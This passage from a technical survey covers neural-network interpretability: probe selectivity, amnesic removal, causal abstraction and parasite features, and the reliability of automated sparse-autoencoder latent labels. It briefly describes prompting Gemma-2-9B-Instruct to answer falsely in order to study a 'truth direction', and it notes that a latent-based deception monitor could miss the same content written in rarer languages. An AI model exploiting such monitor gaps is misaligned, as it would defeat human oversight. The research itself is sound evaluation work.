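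Whether entanglement is an error therefore depends on where it comes from. In the invented network, the vector $(1, 0.8)$ was wrong because the network ignored colour. Now suppose that the network mixes the two concepts, so that a red object adds 0.8 to the "triangle" unit. A balanced example set would then also give $(1, 0.8)$, and the derivative of 0.8 would be correct, since painting an object red would raise the output by that amount. Separating the vectors would hide the network's use of colour. In a linear case like this one, a balanced example set is enough to tell whether the entanglement comes from the examples or from the network.

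A network trained on outdoor photographs may recognise the sky partly by its colour. A "sky" vector that includes blue would then represent the network accurately, but the name "sky" could still mislead people. Someone told that the network relies on the sky will expect it to work on an overcast day, and will not expect it to respond to a blue wall in the same way.

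## Encoded but not used: what probes and interventions can show

A concept vector may have no effect on a network's output even if it responds only to the concept it is named after. A probe can't show whether the network uses the concept, and an intervention can show this only under conditions that are easy to violate.

### What a probe can learn without the network's help

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success is due to the network. A flexible probe with enough examples can learn almost any task from activations that only identify the word. For example, it can memorise that "dog" is a noun even if the network doesn't encode which words are nouns.

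Hewitt and Liang tested probes on ELMo, a language model. In the real task, the probe assigns one of 45 parts of speech to each word in a sentence. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets one of the 45 tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "dog" might always be an adverb. Because these tags are random, ELMo can't have learned them from text, and the probe has to memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the probe's accuracies on the two tasks its selectivity.

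| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The second probe's 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo, since the probe did almost as well with meaningless tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy may have been higher on the first layer only because probes can identify words from it more easily.

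Control tasks have their own weaknesses. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that they may be trivial and unlike natural language. "Run" can be a noun or a verb, but a control task always gives it the same tag, so there is no ambiguity to resolve. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether success on random tags comes from the probe alone. The same probes were substantially less accurate on the random tags when they were applied to a network whose values were random. This makes sense, because a probe can memorise a tag for each word only if the activations make the words easy to tell apart.

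Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) ran a check of this kind in *LLMs Explain't*. They tested a common method that uses a language model's vectors for single words to predict the properties people associate with those words. On one standard list of properties, the method scored 0.25. With the properties shuffled, it still scored 0.10, out of a highest possible score of 0.13. The paper exaggerates when it describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but a method that scores 0.10 on shuffled properties clearly gets part of its score from the layout of the data.

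### Concepts that the task never needed

Even a perfectly selective probe would show only that the network encodes the concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested whether networks encode concepts that are useless for their task, which was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of sentence pairs and kept only those with both sentences in the past tense. Tense is then the same in every pair, so it can't help a network choose the answer. They made similar collections in which every subject, or every object, was singular.

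They trained several networks on each collection and compared them with networks trained on equally large samples of ordinary pairs. They then probed all the networks for the property in question, using new sentences in which it varied. The probes were right 72–83% of the time for both groups of networks, compared with 50% for guessing. For the simplest type of network, which adds up the vectors of the words, the accuracy for tense was 82.2% after training that made tense useless and 82.4% after training on ordinary pairs. Memorised words can't explain this, because the words that carried the property in the probe's training sentences didn't occur in its test sentences.

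Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probes' accuracy fell to 60–70%. Tense may have been useful for the earlier training, so whether a network "needs" a concept depends on which part of its training we consider. But the probes still did better than chance with random starting vectors. In a further experiment with artificial data, networks encoded properties considerably above chance even when those properties were random noise with respect to the task. The networks were small by current standards, but the argument doesn't depend on size, and a large network has more room for information it doesn't need.

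### Removing the concept

The obvious next step is to take the concept out and see what happens. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, a language model that predicts missing words. They wanted to know, for example, whether the part of speech matters for this prediction. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains, the method uses a linear probe to find the directions that encode the concept, removes them, and measures how much the model's performance changes. If $h$ is the activation vector and $w$ is one such direction, scaled to length one, the removal is

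$$h' = h - (h \cdot w)\,w$$

After this step, every input has a value of zero along $w$. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could predict a property and how important that property was for the task. Probe accuracy therefore can't be used to rank, even roughly, how much a network uses different properties.

Removal can also mislead, as the invented network with red triangles shows. That network uses only its second unit, which detects triangles. For a red triangle the activations are $(1, 1)$ and the output is 1. Removing the first unit, which detects red, correctly leaves the output at 1. But removing the entangled "red" vector $(1, 0.8)$ changes the activations to about $(-0.10, 0.12)$, and the output falls to 0.12. The network then seems to depend heavily on colour, even though it ignores colour. A researcher can also miss a concept that the network uses.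 If the network encodes the concept along two directions and the researcher removes only one, the output may stay the same. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that states the general requirement that a removal must completely remove the property it targets and leave unrelated information unchanged.

### Finding the part of a probe that matters

Tiwari and colleagues studied which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model from Google, factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Their probe was a "truth direction" that separates true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. Removing the whole direction changed the model's answer for 18.1% of the statements, so the model uses it to some extent.

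They then broke the direction down with a sparse autoencoder that has 16,384 latents. They ranked the latents by alignment with the probe, $|w \cdot d_i|$, where $w$ is the probe's direction and $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$. They also ranked them by gradient, which measures how much the model's preference for "True" over "False" would change if the latent changed slightly. Only 12 latents were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance would give fewer than one.

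To test the rankings, they subtracted groups of 16 latents from the activations. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time.

| Latents removed | Answers changed | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned with the probe and strongly active | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
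| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

A researcher who wanted to know what the probe responds to would naturally look at the latents most aligned with it. Removing them disturbed the probe much more than removing the latents that were high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. One reason is that alignment doesn't measure how active a latent is, and a latent that is rarely active can't contribute much. The study shows that the probe's weights alone aren't enough to tell what a model uses. It doesn't show that probes are useless for this, because the group that changed the most answers was also chosen with the help of the probe.

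The abstract reports that removing the shared latents changed 27% of answers, against 6% for latents that only the probe ranks highly, but the 27% comes from removing 54 latents. When the researchers chose the latents on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was much smaller, 12.2% against 8.5%. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one sparse autoencoder. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and the share of correct answers fell from 40% to 33%, so the changes did not make the answers more honest. The latents affect which word the model produces, but this does not show that they represent truth.

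Two other papers found similar gaps. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in Chameleon-7B, a model of images and text, a probe was informative throughout the first 16 layers, but the effect of intervening was by far most clearly concentrated in one of them, which the probe alone couldn't identify. In a second model, BAGEL, a probe worked only in certain layers, and changing the activations along a single direction had no effect. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) compares probes with interventions in models trained on sequences of brackets, where researchers can compute the correct mechanism exactly. Probes could predict all three variables examined, so their success couldn't distinguish the variables the models used from those they merely encoded.

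### Causal abstraction and distributed alignment search

If a removal changes the output, something in the removed part mattered, but it did not necessarily play the role of the named concept. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether it did. A researcher writes down an algorithm that the network might implement and checks whether the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to the same interventions.

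For example, a plausible algorithm for adding two-digit numbers adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits, and computes a carry, which is 1 if the ones digits add up to more than 9 and 0 otherwise. For 27 + 64 the carry is 1 and the answer is 91. For 18 + 11 the carry is 0. If the algorithm adds 27 + 64 but uses the carry from 18 + 11, it gives 81. To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on both problems, copy the part of the activations that supposedly holds the carry from the 18 + 11 run into the 27 + 64 run, and let the computation continue. The network passes the test if it answers 81 and the equivalent holds for other pairs of problems.

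The researchers still have to find the right part of the activations, which may not be a single unit. Distributed alignment search learns a rotation of activation space after which one coordinate should hold the carry. Training adjusts only the rotation and leaves the network fixed, until copying that coordinate produces the answers the algorithm predicts.

Write $h_b$ for the activations on the first problem (the base) and $h_s$ for those on the second (the source). With a rotation or any other invertible linear map, copying one coordinate changes the base activations to

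$$h_b + \big(r \cdot (h_s - h_b)\big)\, w$$

The method measures the difference between the two inputs' activations along the direction $r$ and adds it to the base activations along $w$. These directions are the same for a rotation but can differ for more general linear maps.

### The illusion and the reply

In 2024 Makelov and colleagues described an illusion that such interventions can produce. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises it using two perpendicular directions. One separates the inputs by concept but has no effect on the output. The other doesn't separate the inputs but would affect the output if anything activated it. An intervention along a direction between the two can make the concept appear to control the output.

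An intervention on a concept can change a network's output even if the concept has no influence on the output when the network runs normally. Suppose a layer's first unit is 1 for inputs with the concept and −1 for inputs without it, but the later layers ignore this unit. The second unit is 0 for every input, though the later layers would respond if it changed. Let $r$ and $w$ both be the diagonal, $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$. If the base activations are $(-1, 0)$ and the source activations are $(1, 0)$, the intervention produces $(0, 1)$. The second unit is now 1, so the output changes.

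Makelov and colleagues considered such results unfaithful because they rely on directions that the later layers don't use. Wu and colleagues replied that a faithful representation may also lie partly in such directions. Suppose that the activations for inputs with and without the concept are $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$, and that the later layers again use only the second unit. The concept affects the output here, and the diagonal is its true direction, even though half of the intervention changes the first unit, which the later layers don't use.

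The reply shows that using an ignored direction is not always a fault. But researchers can distinguish the two calculations by checking the unit that affects the output. On ordinary inputs, this unit varies with the concept in the second network and stays constant in the first.

A more basic problem is how much freedom to give the map. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but more flexible maps may be needed because networks may encode some information in ways that no rotation can isolate. In 2025 Sutter, Minder and colleagues showed that if any reversible function is allowed, however irregular, some map will align any network with any algorithm. Roughly, such a map can rearrange the activations input by input, like a lookup table, so that copying a coordinate always gives the desired answer. We then learn nothing about the network from its passing the test. Allowing only linear maps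 seemed a natural safeguard.

### Parasite features

Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that linear maps can also mislead. In English, a verb agrees with its subject in number ("the key is", "the keys are"), and a pronoun agrees with its subject in gender. They begin with a made-up rule that no competent model of English follows, in which the subject's gender decides the verb's number, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are".

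Suppose we add one unit to a layer of an ordinary language model. The unit is −1 when the subject is masculine and 1 when it is feminine. No later layer reads it, so the model behaves exactly as before. The model also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural, which it needs for normal English. A linear map can read the difference in gender from the added unit and write it along the direction for number. Using this map to copy from a sentence about a woman to one about a man turns "is" into "are", as the invented rule requires, although the model doesn't follow that rule. Sutter and colleagues call the result a parasite feature.

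A real model needs no added unit, because it will often have a direction that separates inputs by gender anyway. The results of Ravichander and colleagues make it likely that such directions are common, whether or not a given task needs them. The paper proves that a suitable linear map exists under three conditions:

- There is a steering direction. Pushing the activations far enough one way along it gives one output, and pushing them far enough the other way gives the other output.
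- There is a discriminative direction, along which the two kinds of input form separate groups.
- The groups are tight enough, compared with how far the activations lie from the point where the output changes. The map can then amplify the difference between groups until it changes the output, without amplifying the differences within a group so much that they change it too.

To illustrate the last condition with invented numbers, suppose that sentences about men lie between −1.1 and −0.9 along the gender direction, and sentences about women between 0.9 and 1.1. All of them have singular subjects and lie at −2 along the number direction, where the verb is singular below −1 and plural above 1. Suppose also that the map doubles any difference in gender and adds it along the number direction. Copying from a woman to a man then adds at least 3.6, which moves the activations to at least 1.6 and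 makes the verb plural. Copying from one man to another adds at most 0.4, so the verb stays singular. The conditions don't require any connection between gender and number, and the two directions may even be perpendicular. A rotation can't amplify a difference like this, but the paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

Parasite features cover more cases than the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, because the steering direction can be one that the model uses all the time, and the discriminative direction can be one that it uses for something else. Sutter and colleagues avoid the dispute about ignored directions by arguing that combining two causally unrelated directions is unfaithful in itself.

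#### From gender to verbs, and from carrying to addition

To find parasite features in trained models, the researchers used maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. The map rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to two of the coordinates, and the intervention copies one of those two. In Pythia-1b, a small language model, such a map made the subject's gender control the verb's number more consistently than a plain rotation did. The same was true of Qwen2-1.5b, but in GPT-2 Medium rotations did equally well.

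This case is harmless in practice because nobody would propose the rule, and a quick look at the model's normal sentences would refute it. The carry in addition is different because it was suggested in a well-known benchmark as a feature a model might have. Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99% of two-digit addition problems, but earlier researchers had failed to find a carry in it using rotations. With the slightly more flexible map, Sutter and colleagues could change the tens digit as the algorithm predicts, which by the usual standard counts as finding the carry.

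They then removed the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found in layer 20, where it worked best. The model's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random two-dimensional subspaces gave an average accuracy of 99.12%, with a standard deviation of 0.13, so the small drop may be real. But if the digits are random, 45% of such problems involve a carry, so accuracy should have fallen by much more than 0.3 percentage points if the model had lost its only record of the carry.

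The same method could make the presence of a carry change the answer by any amount from 1 to 9, and it succeeded at least 96.6% of the time for each amount. A real carry in the tens column is worth ten, and there is no reason it should add 3 just as easily. The map evidently needs only a direction that separates problems with a carry from those without one, and another that shifts the answer.

Sutter and colleagues caution that a small drop in accuracy after removing a subspace is strong evidence, but not proof, that the language model doesn't use it, because other parts of the model can compensate. Llama may also encode a carry nonlinearly, where their map couldn't find it, so they don't claim that it has none.

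#### A picture of the difference

Their geometric diagnostic provides separate evidence. They laid out a grid of points over the two coordinates, moved a randomly chosen input's activations to each point, and recorded how the output changed.

For the carry, the picture resembles a square. Problems with a carry lie near one corner, and problems without one lie near the opposite corner. Moving the activations to either of these corners doesn't change the answer. Near the other two corners, the answer changes: it goes up by ten at one and down by ten at the other. The intervention works because copying a single coordinate moves a problem from its own corner to one of the two where the answer changes. Copying both coordinates would move a problem with a carry to where problems without a carry normally lie, and the picture implies that its answer would stay the same.

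The results differed for real subject-verb number agreement. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects in the plural region. The direction that separated the inputs could also be the one that steered the output.

A right angle between the two directions is a warning sign, but one can't rely on it alone, because the paper's definition of a parasite feature doesn't require them to be perpendicular. It seems more useful to check whether ordinary inputs lie in the regions that match their outputs.

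### Evidence for "the network uses this concept"

Changing the feature must at least change the output in the way the concept predicts. This is evidence that the feature is sufficient to control the output, but parasite features also pass this test, as do directions with an even weaker connection to the concept. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) gave models multiple-choice questions with a sentence claiming that an expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points. The study then fitted directions for the named answer and tested whether changing them affected the model when it later explained its choice. In the strongest case, such a direction had a clearly larger effect than a random one with matched geometry, but a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61–76% of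 the effect. Only the part of an effect that exceeds such a control can count as evidence for the concept.

The feature should also be necessary, meaning that removing it harms the behaviour it supposedly explains and little else. A specific prediction about the errors is more informative than overall accuracy. If a subspace holds the carry, removing it should produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten, mostly in problems with a carry, while other problems stay correct. A failed test of necessity is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may compensate for the removal or hold duplicate copies of the feature. After a failed test, Eftekharizadeh recommends concluding only that use is "not established", since the network might use the concept through a pathway that the test didn't touch.

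Both kinds of test should keep the activations close to those the network produces on real inputs. Otherwise the researcher may be observing how the network reacts to a state it never enters, as in the calculation where the second unit was always 0 until the intervention. This isn't a complete safeguard, because a parasite feature can move the activations to values that the network does produce, but only for other kinds of input, as Sutter and colleagues point out. The activations should therefore be typical of inputs that actually differ in the concept, a condition that the carry in Llama doesn't meet.

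Finally, the claim should predict what the network does on inputs that were not used to find the feature. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that correct predictions about unseen data give stronger confidence in a theory, and that research on AI rarely makes them. Held-out examples of the same kind are not enough, because the carry map in Llama succeeded on those too. The new inputs should break the associations in the old ones. For the melanoma classifier, one could take photographs from another hospital, with a different camera and no dark corners, and edit only the edge of the lesion. If the network uses irregular streaks, its output for melanoma should rise when the streaks become uneven and fall when they become regular, and darkening the corners should make no difference.

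## Names given to neurons and sparse-autoencoder latents

A neuron or a sparse-autoencoder latent has no name until someone gives it one. A sparse autoencoder typically has between 16,384 and 262,144 latents, far too many to name by hand, so a language model usually writes the labels. The process has four steps:

1. Run the network on a large collection of text or pictures and record how active the unit is on each input.
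2. Collect the inputs that activate it most strongly.
3. Ask a person or a language model what these inputs have in common. The answer becomes the label.
4. Score the label by how well it predicts which inputs activate the unit.

Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a fully automated method for labelling neurons in 2023. One language model wrote a label for a neuron, and another used only that label to predict how active the neuron would be on each piece of text. They scored the label by comparing these predictions with the real activations. Public directories such as Neuronpedia now list labels of this kind, and researchers consult them when auditing a model or trying to change its behaviour.

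### Why the strongest examples mislead

Suppose that a collection contains a million words and that a latent is active on 10,000 of them. The 20 strongest activations all concern coffee, so a language model labels the latent "coffee". But only 3,000 of the 10,000 activations concern coffee, and the collection mentions coffee 6,000 times. As a detector of coffee, the latent has

$$\text{precision} = \frac{3{,}000}{10{,}000} = 30\%, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{3{,}000}{6{,}000} = 50\%$$

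Someone who relied on the label would be wrong about seven activations out of ten and would miss half the mentions of coffee. The 20 examples show neither problem. Counting only strong activations might raise precision, but it would miss even more mentions of coffee. The weaker activations may still affect what the model writes.

The name a neuron gets also depends on the text used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, a model that predicts missing words. In a collection of 164,246 sentences from the question-and-answer site Quora, the top sentences for a neuron seemed to share a simple pattern. The top sentences from other collections suggested different patterns for the same neuron. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry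 of BERT's activation space and partly to common text collections each covering only a small part of the sentences that English allows. They recommend testing on several collections. Ramaswamy and colleagues later found that the names given to an image network's units also change with the dataset used.

In 2023 Huang and colleagues re-examined the labels that Bills and colleagues had produced. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, recount that labels with very high scores on the original measure turned out to have fairly low F1 scores. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

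$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the coffee latent it is 0.375, where 1 would be perfect.

### Scores that hardly change when the label does

If a label is replaced with a much worse one, its score should fall. Oikarinen and colleagues checked whether 18 common scores meet this requirement. They took units in image and language models whose activity matched a known concept, and damaged the list of inputs that carry the concept. In one test they removed a random half of the list, as if the label had become too narrow. In the other they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if it had become too broad. They then counted the units whose score fell by more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. For six of the scores, averaged over eight settings, the results were:

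| Score | Fell when half the list was removed | Fell when the list was doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most active inputs that fit the label | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Share of inputs fitting the label that activate the unit | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Correlation, on the most active inputs plus random ones | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| Correlation, on all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |

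The first row shows the most common method with human raters, who see the examples with the strongest activations and say whether the label fits. The paper calls this score "recall" because it treats the label as a prediction of the activations, which reverses the usage in the coffee example. Doubling the list never lowered this score. If the strongest examples all concern coffee, the labels "coffee", "drinks" and "things people buy" all get a perfect score.

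Accuracy is a poor measure of how well a label fits because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit. In a million words, the coffee label is wrong about 7,000 words where the latent is active without coffee and 3,000 mentions of coffee where the latent is inactive, so its accuracy is 99%. A label that predicted no activity would also be 99% accurate, since it would be wrong only about the 10,000 words that activate the latent.

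The fourth row shows the type of score that Bills and colleagues used. Oikarinen and colleagues computed it from 25 of the most strongly activating inputs and 25 random ones. The coffee latent doesn't activate on half of the mentions of coffee, but these missed mentions make up only 0.3% of all words, so a random sample of 25 would usually contain none. The score therefore can't reflect the misses. This explains how Huang and colleagues could find low F1 scores for labels that had scored very well.

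Five of the 18 scores passed both tests: F1, correlation over all inputs, and three related measures. In a second experiment, on units whose function was already known, correlation over all inputs was also the best at ranking correct labels above incorrect ones. It reached 0.88, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 for correlation over 25 top and 25 random inputs. The paper acknowledges that passing is only a minimum requirement. A good score measures how well the words fit the activations, not whether the network uses the unit.

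*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that scoring a single label over all inputs costs about $600 when three people rate every picture. Online raters also made mistakes about 13% of the time, which distorts the score most when the concept is rare. If 100 pictures out of 10,000 show a lizard, a rater with that error rate would correctly mark 87 of them but also mark about 1,290 pictures without a lizard. The researchers cut the cost of their whole study from $108,000 to $720 by showing raters the pictures most likely to affect the result and combining the ratings statistically. Of the labelling methods they compared on two image networks, the best described each neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as three parts dog to two parts cat. It beat newer methods in which a language model writes a description. A mixture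 may therefore describe many neurons more accurately than any single name.

### Labels in other languages and other contexts

A label such as "diseases" implies that the latent responds to diseases however someone writes about them. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic. A fixed rule converts one script into the other without loss, so a researcher can change a sentence's script without changing anything else.

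The study used 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with rewordings that native speakers checked. The model was Gemma-3-27B, and the latents and their labels came from public collections. Karne selected latents that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, and that had a label describing content instead of language or spelling. The share of cases in which these latents were silent on another version of the sentence was:

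| Layer | English, reworded | Russian, original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

A latent labelled "Olympic athletes" responded to a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in three of the four forms but not in Serbian Cyrillic. Karne notes that the order of the columns matches how common each form probably is in the model's training text. A user could not tell from the label that the latent's response depends on the form of the text. If a safety team monitored a latent labelled "deception", they might detect deception in English but miss the same content in a rarer language.

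Part of the gap between Serbian and the other languages comes from how the latents were selected. They had to respond to English and Russian, so they were bound to do better in those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets doesn't have this problem, and in layer 53 the latents missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. Karne also recorded activity only at the end of each sentence, so some latents counted as silent may have responded earlier in it. When one latent was silent, a more general one may also have been active in its place.

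A latent can also respond to things its label doesn't cover. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* used public autoencoders for the language model Llama 3.1 to repeat well-known work by the AI company Anthropic. Its title refers to a "coffee" latent that also activated on "coffins". The two words begin with the same four letters, so the latent may have been responding partly to spelling. The paper also found it difficult to tell latents with similar themes apart. When several latents could be labelled "coffee", a user can't tell from the label which of them to watch.

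To correct such errors, researchers need to know whether the problem is in the label or the latent. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a visual tool for checking this. It shows the labels that three language models wrote for each latent, along with three different scores for those labels. A researcher uses this evidence to put the latent into one of five categories. One is for latents with good labels. Two are for bad labels, which omit either a shared pattern of spelling or a shared context such as topic or tone. The other two are for bad latents, which either respond to unrelated things or split a single concept with another latent at an arbitrary boundary. If the coffee latent does respond to spelling, it only needs a new label, whereas fixing a bad latent requires retraining the autoencoder.

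In a case study, three experts used the tool on 16,384 latents. They sorted only a small share themselves, and a classifier trained on their decisions sorted the rest. The tool uses agreement between the language models as a sign that a label is reliable. Kim and colleagues recognise that models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and they add the scores as a second check. But these scores usually depend on a language model too, so the experts' own reading of the examples is the most independent evidence.

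### Splitting and absorption

Some labels fail because of the way researchers train sparse autoencoders. A larger autoencoder may have separate latents for algebra, geometry and so on in place of a single latent for mathematics. This is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found two latents that divide the words beginning with L, one for capital L and one for lowercase l. They consider such a split fairly harmless because both latents are easy to recognise.

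They also describe a worse problem, feature absorption. In an autoencoder for the language model Gemma-2-2B, one latent was active on most words beginning with S (F1 score 0.81). But it was inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word and a probe could tell from the activations that it begins with S. A second latent, which responded to forms of "short" such as "SHORT", had absorbed the information about the first letter.

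To confirm this, Chanin and colleagues removed the second latent's contribution and measured how strongly the model still preferred the correct first letter. This had a far larger effect than removing any other latent. When they first removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent, removing the rest no longer had a significant effect. The second latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the first latent's value. But the second latent was about five times as active on "short" as the first was on other words, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

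Absorption happens because training rewards it. An autoencoder is trained to reproduce the activations accurately while keeping the weights on its latents small. Let $d_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $d_2$ the direction for everything else about "short". Suppose that both have length one, that they are perpendicular, and that both features have strength 1 when the model reads "short". The activation vector is then

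$$a = d_1 + d_2$$

An autoencoder with a separate latent for each feature gives both a weight of 1. A common penalty is the sum of the weights, which here is 2. Now replace the "short" latent with a merged one whose direction also has length one:

$$m = \frac{d_1 + d_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad a = \sqrt{2}\, m$$

This latent reproduces the activations exactly by itself with a weight of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls from 2 to about 1.41. The "starts with S" latent can stay silent. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *C2R*, prove the general result. If the features have strengths $z_1$ and $z_2$, both above zero, merging always lowers the penalty because

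$$\sqrt{z_1^2 + z_2^2} < z_1 + z_2$$

Another popular design limits how many latents can be active at once. This also encourages merging, because one merged latent can replace two active ones.

The merged latent takes up no extra room in the dictionary because "short" always begins with S. If the specific feature sometimes occurred without the general one, the autoencoder would need another latent for those cases. Chanin and colleagues tested this with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature could occur only together with another, the latent for the more general feature did not activate whenever the specific one was present. They found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the autoencoder's size or the strength of its sparsity penalty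 did not prevent it.

An accurate label for the first latent would be "starts with S, except in 'short' and any other words that have absorbed it". A label writer who sees only the strongest activations can't discover the exceptions. Unlike the entanglement of concept vectors, absorption doesn't come from a badly chosen example set, and better examples won't remove it.

### Labels for untrained networks

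Researchers can also test a labelling method on an untrained network with random parameters. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

They trained sparse autoencoders on the ordinary models and on several randomised versions. Some versions had random values throughout, and one kept the trained vectors that represent single words. As a control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector every time a word occurred, so that no word had a consistent representation. For each autoencoder and layer, they sampled 100 latents and had a language model label each one. They then gave the language model text with certain words marked, and it used the label to predict whether those words had activated the latent.

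In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomised versions scored lower than the trained one. Earlier studies of a very small language model and of chess-playing models had also found a clear difference. The overlap therefore depends on the size of the model and the kind of data.

The labels for the randomised networks need not be wrong. Even a random network turns the word "coffee" into a consistent list of numbers, and an autoencoder can find a latent that responds to that word. The label "coffee" would fit it well. Heap and colleagues expected the latents to differ in complexity, so they measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different words. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activity that falls on word $t$, the measure is the entropy

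$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that responds to a single word has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight words has an entropy of 3. In the trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties. In the randomised networks, it was generally lower, and the latents did not become more complex in later layers. So training makes a difference that the usual scores don't measure. Heap and colleagues recommend routinely comparing results with randomised networks.

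Researchers can also randomise the autoencoder instead of the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting points. These autoencoders scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

#### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions in the pictures. This happened because the analysis made so many comparisons. At the usual significance threshold of 0.05, about one comparison in twenty looks significant even when there is no real effect, so a thousand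 comparisons give about 50 false discoveries.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result with a BERT model whose weights are all random. The researchers gave the model 300 sentences from film reviews and tested whether many directions in its activations correlated with the sentiment of the reviews. Several correlations passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. The researchers deliberately omitted the standard correction for multiple comparisons, which they expect would remove the correlations. The probe's result is harder to dismiss as chance, because a random network preserves a good deal of information about its input words, and words such as "dreadful" predict the sentiment.

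The paper therefore proposes that researchers compare a result with what the same method finds in randomised networks, instead of with pure chance. For example, they could run the method on the trained network and on 99 randomised copies. If training made no difference, the trained network would have a 1% chance of scoring highest of the hundred. Researchers can also randomise only part of a network, or use a partly trained version, to find out where a result comes from. For probes, the paper reports that the test removes some false discoveries and makes the remaining effects much smaller.

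Passing such a test means that the result depends on training, but the name can still be wrong. In a trained melanoma classifier, a latent that responds to rulers would pass even if it were labelled "large lesion". The paper traces this to what statisticians call non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the same observations. "Coffee", "hot drinks" and "breakfast" might all fit a latent's 20 strongest examples. Correcting for the number of comparisons won't help to choose between them, but testing new examples that fit only some of the labels, such as tea in the afternoon, would.

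### The case for the labels

Defenders of these labels can point out that many latents do respond to meaning. Karne compared the sets of latents that were active on an English sentence and on a reworded Russian version, which share neither words nor alphabet. The overlap between two sets $A$ and $B$ was measured as

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

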